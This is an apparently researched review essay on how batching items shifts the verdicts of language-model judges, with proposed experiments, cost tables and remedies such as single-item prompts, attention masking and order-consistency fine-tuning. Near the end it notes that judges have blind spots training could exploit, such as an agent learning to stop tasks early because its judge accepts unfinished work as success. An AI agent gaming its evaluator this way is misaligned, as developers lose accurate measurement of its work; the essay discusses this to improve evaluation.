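AUROC is insensitive to these changes because it falls in proportion to the variance that the batch adds to the scores, while the flip rate grows with the square root of that variance. For example, a judge might have an AUROC of 0.80 and a threshold midway between the average scores of harmful and harmless comments. If the batch contributes a tenth of the variance within each group, AUROC is only about 0.012 lower than it would be without that variation, but about 12% of decisions change between batches.

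AUROC is also unaffected by a shift in the threshold, because it depends only on how the judge orders the items. Gemma-4-E4B flagged far fewer comments in batches than it did one at a time, yet its AUROC on harm rose from 0.827 to 0.835. The correlations in *BatchEval* and the ranking scores of Korikov and colleagues have the same limitation, since a uniform shift in the judge's standard leaves them unchanged.

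### Is the single-item verdict the right reference?

Defenders of batching can reply that a changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. Xie and Alanwar tested this by taking the majority verdict from 15 random batches for each item. It differed from the single-item verdict on 8.4–17.8% of items, depending on the model and task. When the two differed, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, and 83% of the time in one of those four. Single-item verdicts did at least as well in the other six, so neither method is reliably closer to human judgement.

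A single-item prompt doesn't seem to give a more typical verdict than a batch does, either. The researchers adjusted the thresholds so that batches and single-item prompts flagged equally many items. The single-item verdict then differed from the majority verdict of 13 batches on 10.4% of items, and the verdict from one further batch differed from it on 11.0%. Rewording the single-item prompt changed its rate of disagreement with the majority by up to 4.5 percentage points.

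When a judge evaluates one comment at a time, its verdict can't depend on which other comments arrived that day. Single-item verdicts are therefore a sensible reference for measuring the influence of other items, but human labels are better for deciding which verdict is correct.

Some uses need only a stable total. A researcher estimating what share of 100,000 tweets discuss content moderation loses little if 7% of the verdicts change in each direction. She still has to check the total, because good accuracy or AUROC doesn't guarantee it, as Gemma's results show. If she compares two forums and batches each separately, the judge may apply a different standard to each.

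In other uses, each individual decision matters. Removing a comment affects the person who wrote it, and a wrong grade affects one student, even if another student's grade changes in the opposite direction. In a systematic review, a wrongly included abstract takes someone a few minutes to read, but a wrongly excluded one may never be checked again.

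## Why the studies disagree on direction, and the experiment that would decide it

In some experiments, judges rate a borderline item lower when the other items in the batch are good, and in others they do so when the other items are bad. One likely reason is that a batch contains both the other items and the verdicts already given on them, which seem to have opposite effects. The studies also differ in what the judge has to write and in what the researchers compare its verdicts with, and either difference can reverse the apparent direction of the effect.

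### Past cases push one way and past decisions the other

The clearest evidence comes from *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of refund and claims decisions. The researchers gave models a written policy, a request and three similar past cases. They chose close calls, meaning requests that their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved in some of four tries and denied in others when it saw no past cases. They then changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of the past cases.

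In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days ago and played for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to discretion. The three past cases were nearly identical to this request and deserved denial. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the recorded decisions in those cases were "deny", and in all six when the researchers changed them to "approve".

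Across 65 such requests, changing the recorded decisions on past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 32.7, which is assimilation. When the past cases appeared without decisions, both models showed contrast instead. DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often when those cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model compares the request with the past cases, so a customer who played for three hours stands out next to three who each played for less than two.

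The contrast does not seem to be a correction towards the right answer. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the contrast was about as large for requests they would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3). But with so few requests, the true difference between the two figures could be more than 20 points in either direction.

The balance between the two effects depends on how similar the cases are. In a separate run, DeepSeek received near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing their recorded decisions moved approvals by 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies of the request being judged. The contrast from the facts was still 22 points.

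In an ordinary batch, decisions mostly match the facts, so both effects operate. If the effects add, good neighbours with "approve" decisions would raise approvals by about 16 points when the neighbours are near-copies of the request (41.7 − 26.2) and lower them by about 13 points when they are not (9 − 22). The same model would show assimilation in one batch and contrast in another. Most moderation queues contain varied comments, which favours contrast, but 25 students' answers to one exam question may be similar enough for assimilation.

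This sum is only a rough guide because Yao and colleagues measured the effect of the facts without any decisions attached. Their models also read the decisions as official records, and a model may give less weight to verdicts it has just written.

### A judge's own earlier verdicts

Xie and Alanwar did edit verdicts that the model had written itself, and one of their edits fits this account. When they shuffled a model's earlier verdicts among the other items, 5–19% of its decisions on harm and grading changed, even though the number of verdicts of each kind stayed the same. The model must therefore use some information about which verdict belongs to which text. If it were only continuing a run of similar answers, shuffling would affect its decisions only by changing which answers came last.

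Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied judges' own verdicts without editing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a new random order. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals immediately after a rejection and 66.6% immediately after an acceptance.

Part of this gap arises because every batch held the same 30 proposals, so each acceptance left one fewer acceptable proposal among the other 29. A judge with a fixed verdict on every proposal would show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. But when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that allows for the quality of each proposal, accepting one proposal still made all three judges less likely to accept the next.

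This is a contrast effect, but its source is unclear because accepted proposals are usually better ones. The judge may be comparing the next proposal with a good text, or it may be avoiding a run of identical verdicts. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that people such as asylum judges and loan officers avoid such runs. Yao and colleagues found that "approve" decisions alone made further approvals more likely. If that result carries over, the good text is the more likely cause.

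Earlier answers can also make a judge less predictable. When Marks and Vollberg had models rate sums of money one after another with their earlier ratings in view, repeated runs of the same model diverged. In some runs the ratings rose steadily with the amount, and in others they jumped almost at once to near the top of the scale. Runs were much more alike when the model rated all the sums in one prompt. The first few answers may therefore set a standard that later ones follow, in whichever direction they go.

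### The studies side by side

The table lists what each study changed, the direction of the effect and the main confound.

| Study | What changed | Direction | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Opening passages all good or all irrelevant | Mostly contrast | The model's own scores were also in view, and the models are old |
| Hida and colleagues | Batches of 20 instead of single studies, in five reviews | Contrast for Llama, unclear for GPT-5-mini | Each review had its own studies and criteria |
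| Li and Ding | Verdict on the previous proposal | Contrast | Accepted proposals were usually better |
| Ghorbanpour and Fraser | Harmful share of a list, from 5% to 50% | Probably assimilation | The model listed only the harmful sentences |
| *AMEL* | Histories with 90% "yes" or 90% "no" | Contrast by the printed formula, assimilation by the author's account | The meaning of the score is unclear |
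| Xie and Alanwar, edited verdicts | All earlier verdicts set to one extreme | Assimilation | The verdicts contradicted the texts |
| Xie and Alanwar, chosen neighbours | Benign or harmful neighbours | Not reported | Compared with single-item verdicts |
| Yao and colleagues, decisions | Decisions recorded for past cases | Assimilation | Near-copies, presented as official records |
| Yao and colleagues, facts | Facts of past cases without decisions | Contrast | Near-copies, and only three of them |

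Assimilation is clearest in studies that changed the verdicts but kept the texts the same. Studies that changed the texts usually found contrast, even when the model's own verdicts changed along with them. The histories in *AMEL* contained varied items, so this account predicts contrast there too, as the printed formula implies.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists are the main exception, which may be because their prompt included the instruction "If unsure, output nothing." In a list with little harm, a model with only a few doubtful candidates might return an empty answer. In a list with several obvious slurs, it has to return something, and it may then add the doubtful sentences. The mix would seem to have changed the model's assessment of how harmful those sentences were, even though it had not.

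### When batching itself makes a judge less strict

Comparing batches with single-item verdicts creates a different problem, because batching can change verdicts even when the mix doesn't. In Xie and Alanwar's random batches, where the mix stayed roughly constant, Granite-3.3-8B flagged 43% of comments, compared with 59% when it judged them alone. Three of the four larger models they tested also flagged fewer comments in batches, by 9–17 percentage points.

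Suppose a judge flags 60% of borderline comments when it rates them one at a time and 45% when it rates them in a batch, whatever else the batch contains. A researcher who tests it only in friendly batches will see a 15-point drop and conclude that its verdicts follow the mix. Another who tests it only in abusive batches will see the same drop and call it contrast. Comparing the friendly batches with the abusive ones would show that the mix made no difference.

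A judge that is very strict when it sees items one at a time is especially likely to mislead in this way. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models flagged too many sentences when judging them singly, so they could become much less strict in a list, and in a mild list that change looks like assimilation. Only the difference between the results for their mild and harmful lists measures the effect of the mix.

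This objection doesn't undermine Hida and colleagues' results for Llama. Batches made the model include more studies in four reviews and far fewer in the fifth. A general loss of strictness cannot explain both changes, though differences between the reviews could.

### The missing experiment

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether the mix of items changes language models' verdicts. No study of any model, including frontier reasoning models, lowers the share of bad items step by step, as Levari and colleagues did with students, or changes the range of the items separately from their ranks.

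*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) used a similar design to study shopping choices. It varied how many of eight examples in the prompt presented a purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical need, and measured how often Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models chose the premium version of a product. The mix of examples had the largest effect on products that were neither clearly pleasurable nor clearly practical, so a test of model judges should concentrate on borderline items.

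A test that could decide between the four views might use 200 borderline comments as fixed targets. Each batch would hold five targets and 20 neighbours from a pool of clear cases. The mix would vary, with one, five, ten or fifteen of the neighbours being harmful (5%, 25%, 50% or 75%). Every target would appear in ten batches of each mix, with random neighbours in a random order. Each group of five targets would keep the same slots in all four mixes, so that position could not explain differences between mixes.

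The targets have to be borderline for the particular judge. If a judge never flags a comment, that comment can't show a shift towards leniency, however strongly its neighbours influence the judge. Yao and colleagues wrote 310 candidate requests for their public policies, and only 65 were borderline for DeepSeek. In their other set of 34 requests, also chosen for DeepSeek, Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each gave the same answer both times on 32. At DeepSeek's rate, finding 200 targets would take about 950 candidates per model.

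In one arm of the experiment, the model would write a verdict on each of 25 comments in turn, with its earlier verdicts in view. In the other, it would read the same comments but judge only one, with no earlier verdicts to follow. Reasoning models can work out verdicts on the other comments before they answer, so they would need a further run with reasoning switched off, where the developer allows it. The model would also judge each target comment on its own ten times, to measure the effect of batching itself.

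The neighbours have known labels, so the model's verdicts on them give its hit rate and false-alarm rate in each mix. But if the model judges every neighbour correctly, the rates will stay at 100% and 0% and can't be used to estimate its threshold. Some neighbours should therefore be only moderately clear, such as a mild insult or a blunt but fair criticism.

People would rate the same batches without feedback, since feedback can reverse the effect in humans. Each person should see only one mix, because a standard learned in one batch could carry over to the next. Fifty people per mix, each rating eight batches, would give as many verdicts on the targets as the model does.

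### What each view predicts

Two of the views give numerical predictions, which the table shows for a target comment halfway between the mildest and the most severe. Those two extremes are the same in every mix. The first row uses range-frequency theory with equal weights on range and rank. The second uses the formula for the odds of abuse, applied to a comment whose wording is three times as common in abusive comments as in harmless ones.

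| Harmful share of neighbours | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by range and rank | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Chance of abuse, given the mix | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If judges shift against the mix (contrast), they should flag the targets most often in the mildest batches and less often with each step up in severity. If they shift with it (assimilation), the order should be reversed. In the arm where judges see no earlier verdicts, assimilation caused by copying those verdicts should disappear, but assimilation caused by estimating how common abuse is should remain. Contrast should be stronger in that arm if Yao and colleagues' results hold for a model's own verdicts.

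If order and position matter most, the average verdict would hardly change between mixes, but the same target would often get different verdicts in different batches. Its verdict would differ between two batches with the same mix about as often as between two with different mixes. If batching is harmless, the average would also hardly change, and verdicts would change no more often than they do when someone rewords the instructions.

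To distinguish range-frequency theory from a quota, the researchers could repeat the 25% mix with a threat twice as far from the mildest comment as the previous worst comment was. The theory predicts that the target's judgement would fall from 0.63 to 0.50, while a quota would leave the target's verdict unchanged.

### How precise the answer would be

With 200 targets in ten batches each, every mix yields 2,000 verdicts on the targets in each arm. If about half of these are flags, the standard error of the difference between two mixes is

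√(0.25/2,000 + 0.25/2,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. This treats all the verdicts as independent, which they are not.

Verdicts from the same batch tend to agree. Li and Ding found that their judges were stricter in some batches than in others, although every batch contained the same proposals. The variances they report imply a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.19 between verdicts on two borderline items in one batch. With five targets per batch, this correlation multiplies the variance of the result by about 1.3 to 1.7 (1 + 4 × the correlation) and raises the standard error to between 1.8 and 2.1 points.

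The mix may also affect some targets more than others. In *AMEL*, differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variance in scores, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points. That figure pools twelve models, and the spread for a single model could well be larger. A standard deviation of 20 points would bring the standard error to between 2.3 and 2.5.

With a standard error of 2.5 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 7 points. That shift is much smaller than the 26-point contrast in DeepSeek's decisions or the 54-point rise that Devine and colleagues found for one shade among younger adults. The human comparison would be less precise, because some people are stricter than others regardless of what they have just read. If flag rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across people, the standard error would be about 3.4 points.

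Showing that the mix doesn't matter is harder than detecting a large effect. With a standard error of 2.5 points, even a measured difference of zero would be consistent with a true shift of up to 5 points in either direction. Ruling out shifts above 2 points would take about six times as many targets. Running more batches with the same 200 targets would not be enough, because it would not reduce the variation between targets.

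## What removes the influence of the other items

The direction of the effect will remain uncertain until someone runs that experiment, but people who use model judges can still try to remove it. If the judge sees each comment alone, the other comments can't shift its standard in either direction. Less drastic remedies keep the batch and try to limit its influence. Researchers have tested most of these on random batches, so we know more about how well they reduce the effects of item order and of which items share a batch than about how well they work when the mix changes.

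### Telling the judge to ignore the other items

The easiest remedy to try is an extra sentence in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar's grading and star-rating prompts already had one, but their harm prompt did not. A new random batch still changed about as many grading decisions (11–22%) as harm decisions (13–16%). The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether the sentence helped a little, but the verdicts still depended on the other items. In their earlier study of Chinese comments, they tried removing the phrase "read in context" from the question and quoting the target comment in the question. Neither change eliminated the effect.

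Warnings have had mixed results against related biases. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* separately tested a warning to disregard the details of a previous evaluation and an instruction to reason step by step. Neither reduced the overall shift in scores for the one model and task tested, although the warning improved accuracy in a second experiment on labelled industry data. The paper also cites a survey that found warnings effective against several cognitive biases in language models.

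To follow such an instruction fully, a judge would have to know what verdict it would have given without the other items. People seem to have the same difficulty, since telling the Harvard students to answer consistently didn't reduce their shift. In Hida and colleagues' balanced review, stating the prevalence didn't correct the models' strictness either.

### Voting over several runs

A remedy that takes more computation is to judge each batch several times in different orders and use the majority verdict on each item. Xie and Alanwar had the five smaller models judge two random divisions of the items in nine orders each, and counted how often the majority verdicts from the two divisions differed. Majority verdicts flipped 71–76% as often as single-run verdicts with three orders, 60–69% as often with five, and 52–60% as often with nine. For Qwen3-8B on harm, using nine orders reduced the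 flip rate from 14.1% to 7.6%.

Reordering can't remove the effect of membership, because every order contains the same items. If a borderline comment shares its batch with 24 friendly remarks, it does so in all nine runs. When a judge averages an item's scores over m orders, the variance that the batch still contributes is

remaining variance = membership + (order, slot and interaction) ÷ m

For Qwen3-8B on harm, the batch contributed about 0.12 of the variance in scores. Perhaps 0.02 of that came from which items were in the batch, and the rest came from their order. Averaging scores over nine orders would leave 0.02 + 0.10/9, or about 0.03. That is a quarter of the batch's original variance, but about half of the changed verdicts would remain because their number grows with the square root of that variance. Even with unlimited orders, the researchers' model predicts that 4.5–8.9% of decisions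 would still differ between batches.

A majority vote is also less efficient than an average, because it doesn't use how far each score was from the threshold. The researchers estimate that without any membership effect, nine votes would leave 42–45% of the flips, compared with 34–37% for averaged scores.

Batching an item with different items in each run works better. In the main experiment, taking the majority verdict across three different batches left roughly 57–71% of the flips. But this method averages only over the mixes that occur in the queue. If 5% of a forum's comments are abusive, nearly every random batch will be mild, so a judge that becomes harsher in mild batches will be harsher in most runs.

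Taking the majority verdict across several batches doesn't reproduce single-item verdicts either. Averaged over the five models and two tasks, verdicts from one random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 16.0% of decisions, and majority verdicts from fifteen batches differed on 12.6%. Going from nine batches to fifteen changed this rate by at most 0.7 percentage points for any model and task, so adding more batches would hardly help.

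### Adjusting the threshold or the mix

If batching makes a judge more lenient overall, the user can lower the threshold until batches flag as many items as single prompts do. Xie and Alanwar tried this with the majority verdicts from fifteen batches. For Gemma-4-E4B on harm, disagreement with single-item verdicts fell from 17.8% to 8.9%, and for Granite-3.3-8B it fell from 17.6% to 9.8%. For Qwen3-4B on harm, it hardly changed (10.2% to 10.1%). Across all ten combinations of model and task, 82% of the disagreement remained.

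Recalibration corrects a shift that all items share, but not one that raises some comments' scores and lowers others'. The figures are also a best case, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same items on which they measured the disagreement. A user would have to choose it using one set of comments and apply it to the next, and the right correction might differ between a friendly forum and an abusive one.

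Another option is to control the mix itself. In experiments by Frohmann and colleagues, distributing search results evenly across prompts improved the unmodified model's ranking. This made scores from different prompts easier to compare, but it didn't make them less dependent on order. The sets of results the model kept under different orders overlapped about as much as before (0.443 compared with 0.439).

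Alternating good and bad items, as Temkit suggests, may prevent a judge from drifting within a batch, but it requires both kinds of items. A batch of 20 comments from a forum with 5% abuse contains one abusive comment on average. Balancing that batch would mean adding 18 known abusive comments, which would nearly double the length of the prompt. The judge would then get the same mix every day, but any standard it took from that mix would suit a forum where half the comments are abusive.

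Pooling comments from several forums and shuffling them before batching is simpler. The judge then reads comments from the friendly forum and the abusive one alongside the same mix of other comments, so a difference in mix can't bias a comparison between the two. Pooling doesn't protect comparisons over time if abuse becomes rarer on all the forums at once.

### Reference items in every batch

Users could also put the same few reference items in every batch, for example a friendly remark, a borderline insult and a death threat. According to range-frequency theory, this would help only partly. The friendly remark and the threat would keep the range constant, but a borderline comment's rank would still depend on the rest of the batch.

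In the earlier example with equal weights on range and rank, the comment's judgement was 0.65 in the mild batch and 0.35 in the severe one. If reference items made up half of each batch, and half of those items were milder than the comment, the judgements would be 0.575 and 0.425. Reference items would thus have to fill half of each batch to halve the difference.

The available evidence comes from judging items one at a time. For *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had models separately score four responses to each of 1,753 requests and checked whether the correct response got the highest score. Adding one scored example to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%. An example from a different category of request helped as much as some examples from the same category, which suggests that it helped the model use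 the scale, not understand the task. When the researchers averaged eight scores per response, the example made almost no difference (81.7% at best, compared with 81.5% without it).

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares two ways of using items that people have already rated. Rescaling a judge's scores to match the human ratings was unreliable with fewer than about 40 such items, but showing the judge the same items as examples helped. The judge has to be able to interpret the examples correctly, so *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tests whether judges can distinguish known correct answers from known incorrect ones before using those answers to define the ends of a scale.

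None of this shows that reference items make a judge less sensitive to the mix. They could also shift its verdicts themselves, since Yao and colleagues found that models follow the decisions attached to similar cases. That shift would at least be more consistent if the references and their labels stayed the same.

Reference items may be more useful for detecting a shift in a judge's standard than for correcting it. If a judge flags the same borderline insult in 80% of mild batches and 40% of severe ones, its standard has shifted, and the user can see this without knowing the correct verdict on any new comment.

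### Training a judge to ignore the order

Frohmann and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. Their method, order-consistency fine-tuning, shows a model the same 20 search results in two random orders and adjusts it to reduce

loss = (score in the first order − target score)² + λ × variance of the score across orders

averaged over the 20 results. The target comes from a teacher model, which by default is the same model before training. The second term penalises scores that change with the order, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first term is necessary because a model that gave everything the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless.

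On search results, the sets that Qwen3-4B kept under different orders overlapped by 0.84 after this training, compared with 0.66 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same task. Ranking quality was about the same. Averaging the untrained model's results over ten orders gave an overlap of only 0.71 and took ten times as much computation per query. In the question-answering test, reordering the passages still changed 12.5% of answers after this training, compared with 17.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

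The new training also addresses the effect of which items are in the batch only indirectly, because the two orders always contain the same items. When the researchers replaced candidates in the pool, instability was 0.031 after the new training and 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 0.5 means unrelated ones. Some of the benefit therefore remains when the other items change. To target prevalence, a developer could apply the same penalty to differences between an item's scores in a mild batch and a severe one.

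### One item per prompt

The only way to completely remove the influence of other items is to give the model just the instructions and one item at a time. This used to be expensive because every prompt repeated the instructions at full price. With prefix caching, the provider stores the model's processing of the opening text that prompts share, and charges less to reuse it. That text contains only the instructions, so caching can't carry anything over from one item to the next.

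Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the input cost, where S is the number of tokens in the instructions, L is the number in each item, k is the number of items in a batch, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The table shows the cost per item, measured in full-price input tokens, with 1,000 tokens of instructions, batches of 25 and cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price.

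| Method | Cost per item | Comments of 100 tokens | Essays of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | S + L | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| One item per prompt, cached | c × S + L | 200 | 1,100 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 140 | 1,040 |
| Batch, cached | c × S/k + L | 104 | 1,004 |

Without a cache, judging short comments one at a time costs almost eight times as much as batching them. With a cache, it costs 43% more than an uncached batch and about twice as much as a cached batch. For essays, the difference is 10% or less. Judging items one at a time is cheaper than uncached batching when a batch holds fewer than ten items. Voting over nine orderings of a cached batch would cost about 936 units per short comment, more than four times as much as judging each comment alone, and would still leave about half the verdict flips.

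These figures leave out the model's output and the one-time cost of storing the instructions. Caching also requires all the shared text to come before the item, so a prompt that ends with the question has to be rearranged. Xie and Alanwar report that Anthropic and OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the input price for cached tokens on current models, but store only prefixes above a minimum length of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model.

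If a prefix must have at least 2,048 tokens to be reused, 1,000 tokens of instructions are too short. Adding worked examples to reach the minimum would bring the cost to about 305 units per comment, still far below 1,100. People who run a model on their own hardware can reuse a prefix of any length with almost no extra computation.

### Hiding the other items from the model

Someone who controls the model's software can keep all the items in one prompt and still isolate them. A language model processes each token by taking a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, a step called attention. A mask can set some of these weights to zero:

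weight of token j = e^(sⱼ + mⱼ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens

Here sⱼ measures how relevant token j is to the one being processed, and mⱼ is 0 if the token is visible and −∞ if it is hidden. Since e^(−∞) is zero, a hidden token has no influence. For a judge, the mask would leave the instructions and the current item visible and hide every other item and its verdict.

The mask alone isn't enough, because models also use each token's position. The twentieth comment would be positioned much further from the instructions than the first. The software therefore gives every comment the position it would have if it directly followed the instructions.

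Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* to answer many questions about one passage without retraining the models. On four datasets, between 91% and 100% of the answers exactly matched those from separate prompts. On multiple-choice questions, whose one-token answers are most like verdicts, at least 99% matched. Rounding accounts for the remaining differences.

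Masking can also save time. With short passages and multiple-choice answers, it processed 2.1 to 2.7 times as many questions per second as separate prompts. Ordinary prefix caching was faster than masking when the shared text was a medical record of nearly 12,000 tokens.

*From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a similar system at LinkedIn that scores many items in one pass. Each item gets the score it would have received alone, apart from rounding.

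Masking isolates the items from one another, so the model can't compare them, and this can reduce quality. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) trained models to rank 25 films or books for a user, with and without isolation. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure agreement between rankings of the same items presented in different orders. For a small Llama model ranking films, isolation raised τ from 0.886 to 0.988 but lowered ranking quality from 0.849 to 0.817 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell more for a Mistral model ranking books, from 0.462 to 0.417.

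The method's mask alone gave a τ of 0.919 on the film data, while equal positions alone gave 0.539. Hiding the other items therefore accounted for most of the effect, but the positions mattered too.

Customers who reach a model only through a provider's interface generally can't change its attention mask, so they have to use separate prompts. Xie and Alanwar note that some masking methods hide the items from one another but still let the model read all of them when it writes its answer. Even with a mask, numbered labels can reveal an item's position.

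### What isolation leaves in place

A judge that sees one item at a time applies the same standard whatever the mix, but that standard still depends on its training and instructions. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, rewording the single-item prompt changed 3–8% of harm and grading decisions.

Differences between models can be much larger. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Moving to a newer version of the same model shifted marks by up to 133 points. A school that switched versions from one year to the next could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing.

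Sunkavalli recommends adjusting each model's marks using 30 to 100 essays that people have already marked, and having the model re-mark a fixed set of essays at regular intervals. Having the old and new versions of a model mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study. The adjustment reduced the 133-point shift to almost nothing but didn't remove the models' disagreements about particular essays. Averaging repeated marks from the same model made them more stable but not more accurate.

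## What follows when model judges replace human raters in a chain of evaluation

Developers of AI systems use verdicts to decide what to build next, whereas moderators, teachers and reviewers usually act on a verdict only once. Developers train a system on the outputs a judge approved, or keep whichever of two versions the judge flags less often, and then have a judge evaluate the new system. If the judge's standard shifts in one round, the error can affect the next system and sometimes the next judge.

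### How verdicts shape the next system

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a long chain of this kind, called recursive reward modelling. People first train a system with their own feedback. That system then helps them evaluate the outputs of a second one, which helps them evaluate a third, and so on. For example, to train a system that writes research papers, people would use another that checks whether the experiments were sound. The plan depends on outputs being easier to evaluate than to produce.

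As the chain gets longer, people do a smaller share of the evaluation, and the successive systems may be copies of one model. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes grow from one system to the next or whether developers can set up the training to correct them.

Most current chains are simpler, and a model judge often does the scoring without a person. Kim and Choi (2026) write in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that much of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, now relies on model judges and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average.

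Researchers also use model judges to compare systems. According to *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), half the papers in a hand-checked set on long-text generation used them, and a fifth of those papers used them for some qualities that no person rated. Some developers also retrain the judge. In *ImageRSI* (2026), the judge of an image generator stays fixed during a task, but the developers retrain it between rounds on scores and explanations written by models.

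### Why flaws become rare

If training works, each new system makes fewer of the mistakes that the judge looks for. Their prevalence therefore falls without the deliberate manipulation that Levari and colleagues needed with their dots. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for instance, the judge gave fewer answers a reward of zero as training went on. A judge that was growing more lenient could also have produced this decline, because it was measured from verdicts rather than actual flaws.

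*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports a less clear case, in which a judge checked generated images of people wearing given clothes. The judge marked 11–14% of the items on its checklist as failed early in training, but only 3% when the system's reward peaked. The share later rose to 15%, and to 19% by the end. The paper presents this as evidence that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. A judge that became stricter once failures were rare would produce this pattern, but the system's score also collapsed after the peak, so the images may have become worse.

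Prevalence doesn't have to keep falling, because developers often move on to harder tasks when a system improves. Training also changes the kinds of flaws that remain, since it tends to remove the ones the judge catches and leave the ones it misses. If a judge catches 360 of 400 flaws and training eliminates those 360, the judge may miss all 40 that remain. Its hit rate would then fall from 90% to zero with no change in its threshold.

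Judges have blind spots that training could exploit. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success, and this error made up two-thirds of the judges' errors overall. An agent trained by such a judge could learn to stop early, and the judge would still approve.

### Three judges over three rounds

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a judge check 1,000 outputs in each of three rounds, and the true number of flawed outputs falls from 400 to 100 to 20. Three possible judges behave identically in the first round. As flaws become rarer, one keeps a fixed threshold, another becomes stricter (contrast), and the third becomes more lenient (assimilation).

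| Round | True flaws | Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged | False alarms | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | All three | 0.90 | 0.05 | 390 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | Fixed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 135 | 45 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | Contrast | 0.95 | 0.10 | 185 | 90 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | Assimilation | 0.81 | 0.02 | 99 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 20 | Fixed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 67 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | Contrast | 0.97 | 0.20 | 215 | 196 | 1 |
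| 3 | 20 | Assimilation | 0.40 | 0.005 | 13 | 5 | 12 |

Between the second and third rounds, true flaws fall by 80%. The number of outputs the fixed judge flags falls by only half, because most of its flags are now false alarms. The contrast judge flags more outputs than before, so the improved system looks worse. A developer who used the contrast judge and kept the system with fewer flags would choose the second one, which has five times as many flaws as the third.

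The assimilating judge's total looks best, with 13 outputs flagged when 20 are flawed, but it misses 12 of the 20 flaws. By the last round it is also worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, with a d′ of 2.3, down from 2.9. If its threshold had moved but its d′ had stayed at 2.9, it would have caught about 13 flaws at the same false-alarm rate and missed 7.

Developers can correct a flagged total if they know the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates these rates from a small set of outputs with known labels and uses them to adjust the failure rate that a test allows. The same relation gives an estimate of the true share of flaws:

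true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the fixed judge in the third round, this is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 2%, which is correct. But if the developer kept using rates measured in the first round, the contrast judge's total would imply about 194 flaws instead of 20. The assimilating judge's total would imply minus 44, an impossible count that would at least alert the developer to the error. The developer therefore has to measure the rates in the current round, which is difficult when flaws are scarce. A random sample of 200 outputs from the third round would contain only about four flaws.

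The shifts would affect training differently. Suppose the developer uses GRPO with yes-or-no verdicts on groups of eight answers, and each answer has the same independent chance of a flag. At the third-round flag rates, 43% of groups would contain both verdicts with the fixed judge, 86% with the contrast judge and 10% with the assimilating judge. A group with eight identical verdicts gives the system no information about which answer is better. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the same for any judge score that is constant within a group.

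The assimilating judge would therefore provide little further training signal. The contrast judge would provide plenty, but 91% of its flags would be on sound outputs. If those false alarms were random, they would mostly add noise. If they fell mainly on blunt answers, for example, training would make the system less blunt even though those answers were sound.

### How a shift gets through the context

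If a mix with fewer flaws changes the judge's standard, the batch effects that Xie and Alanwar measured can shift verdicts in a later round. Judging one output per prompt prevents this kind of shift and adds only a modest cost when the provider caches the instructions.

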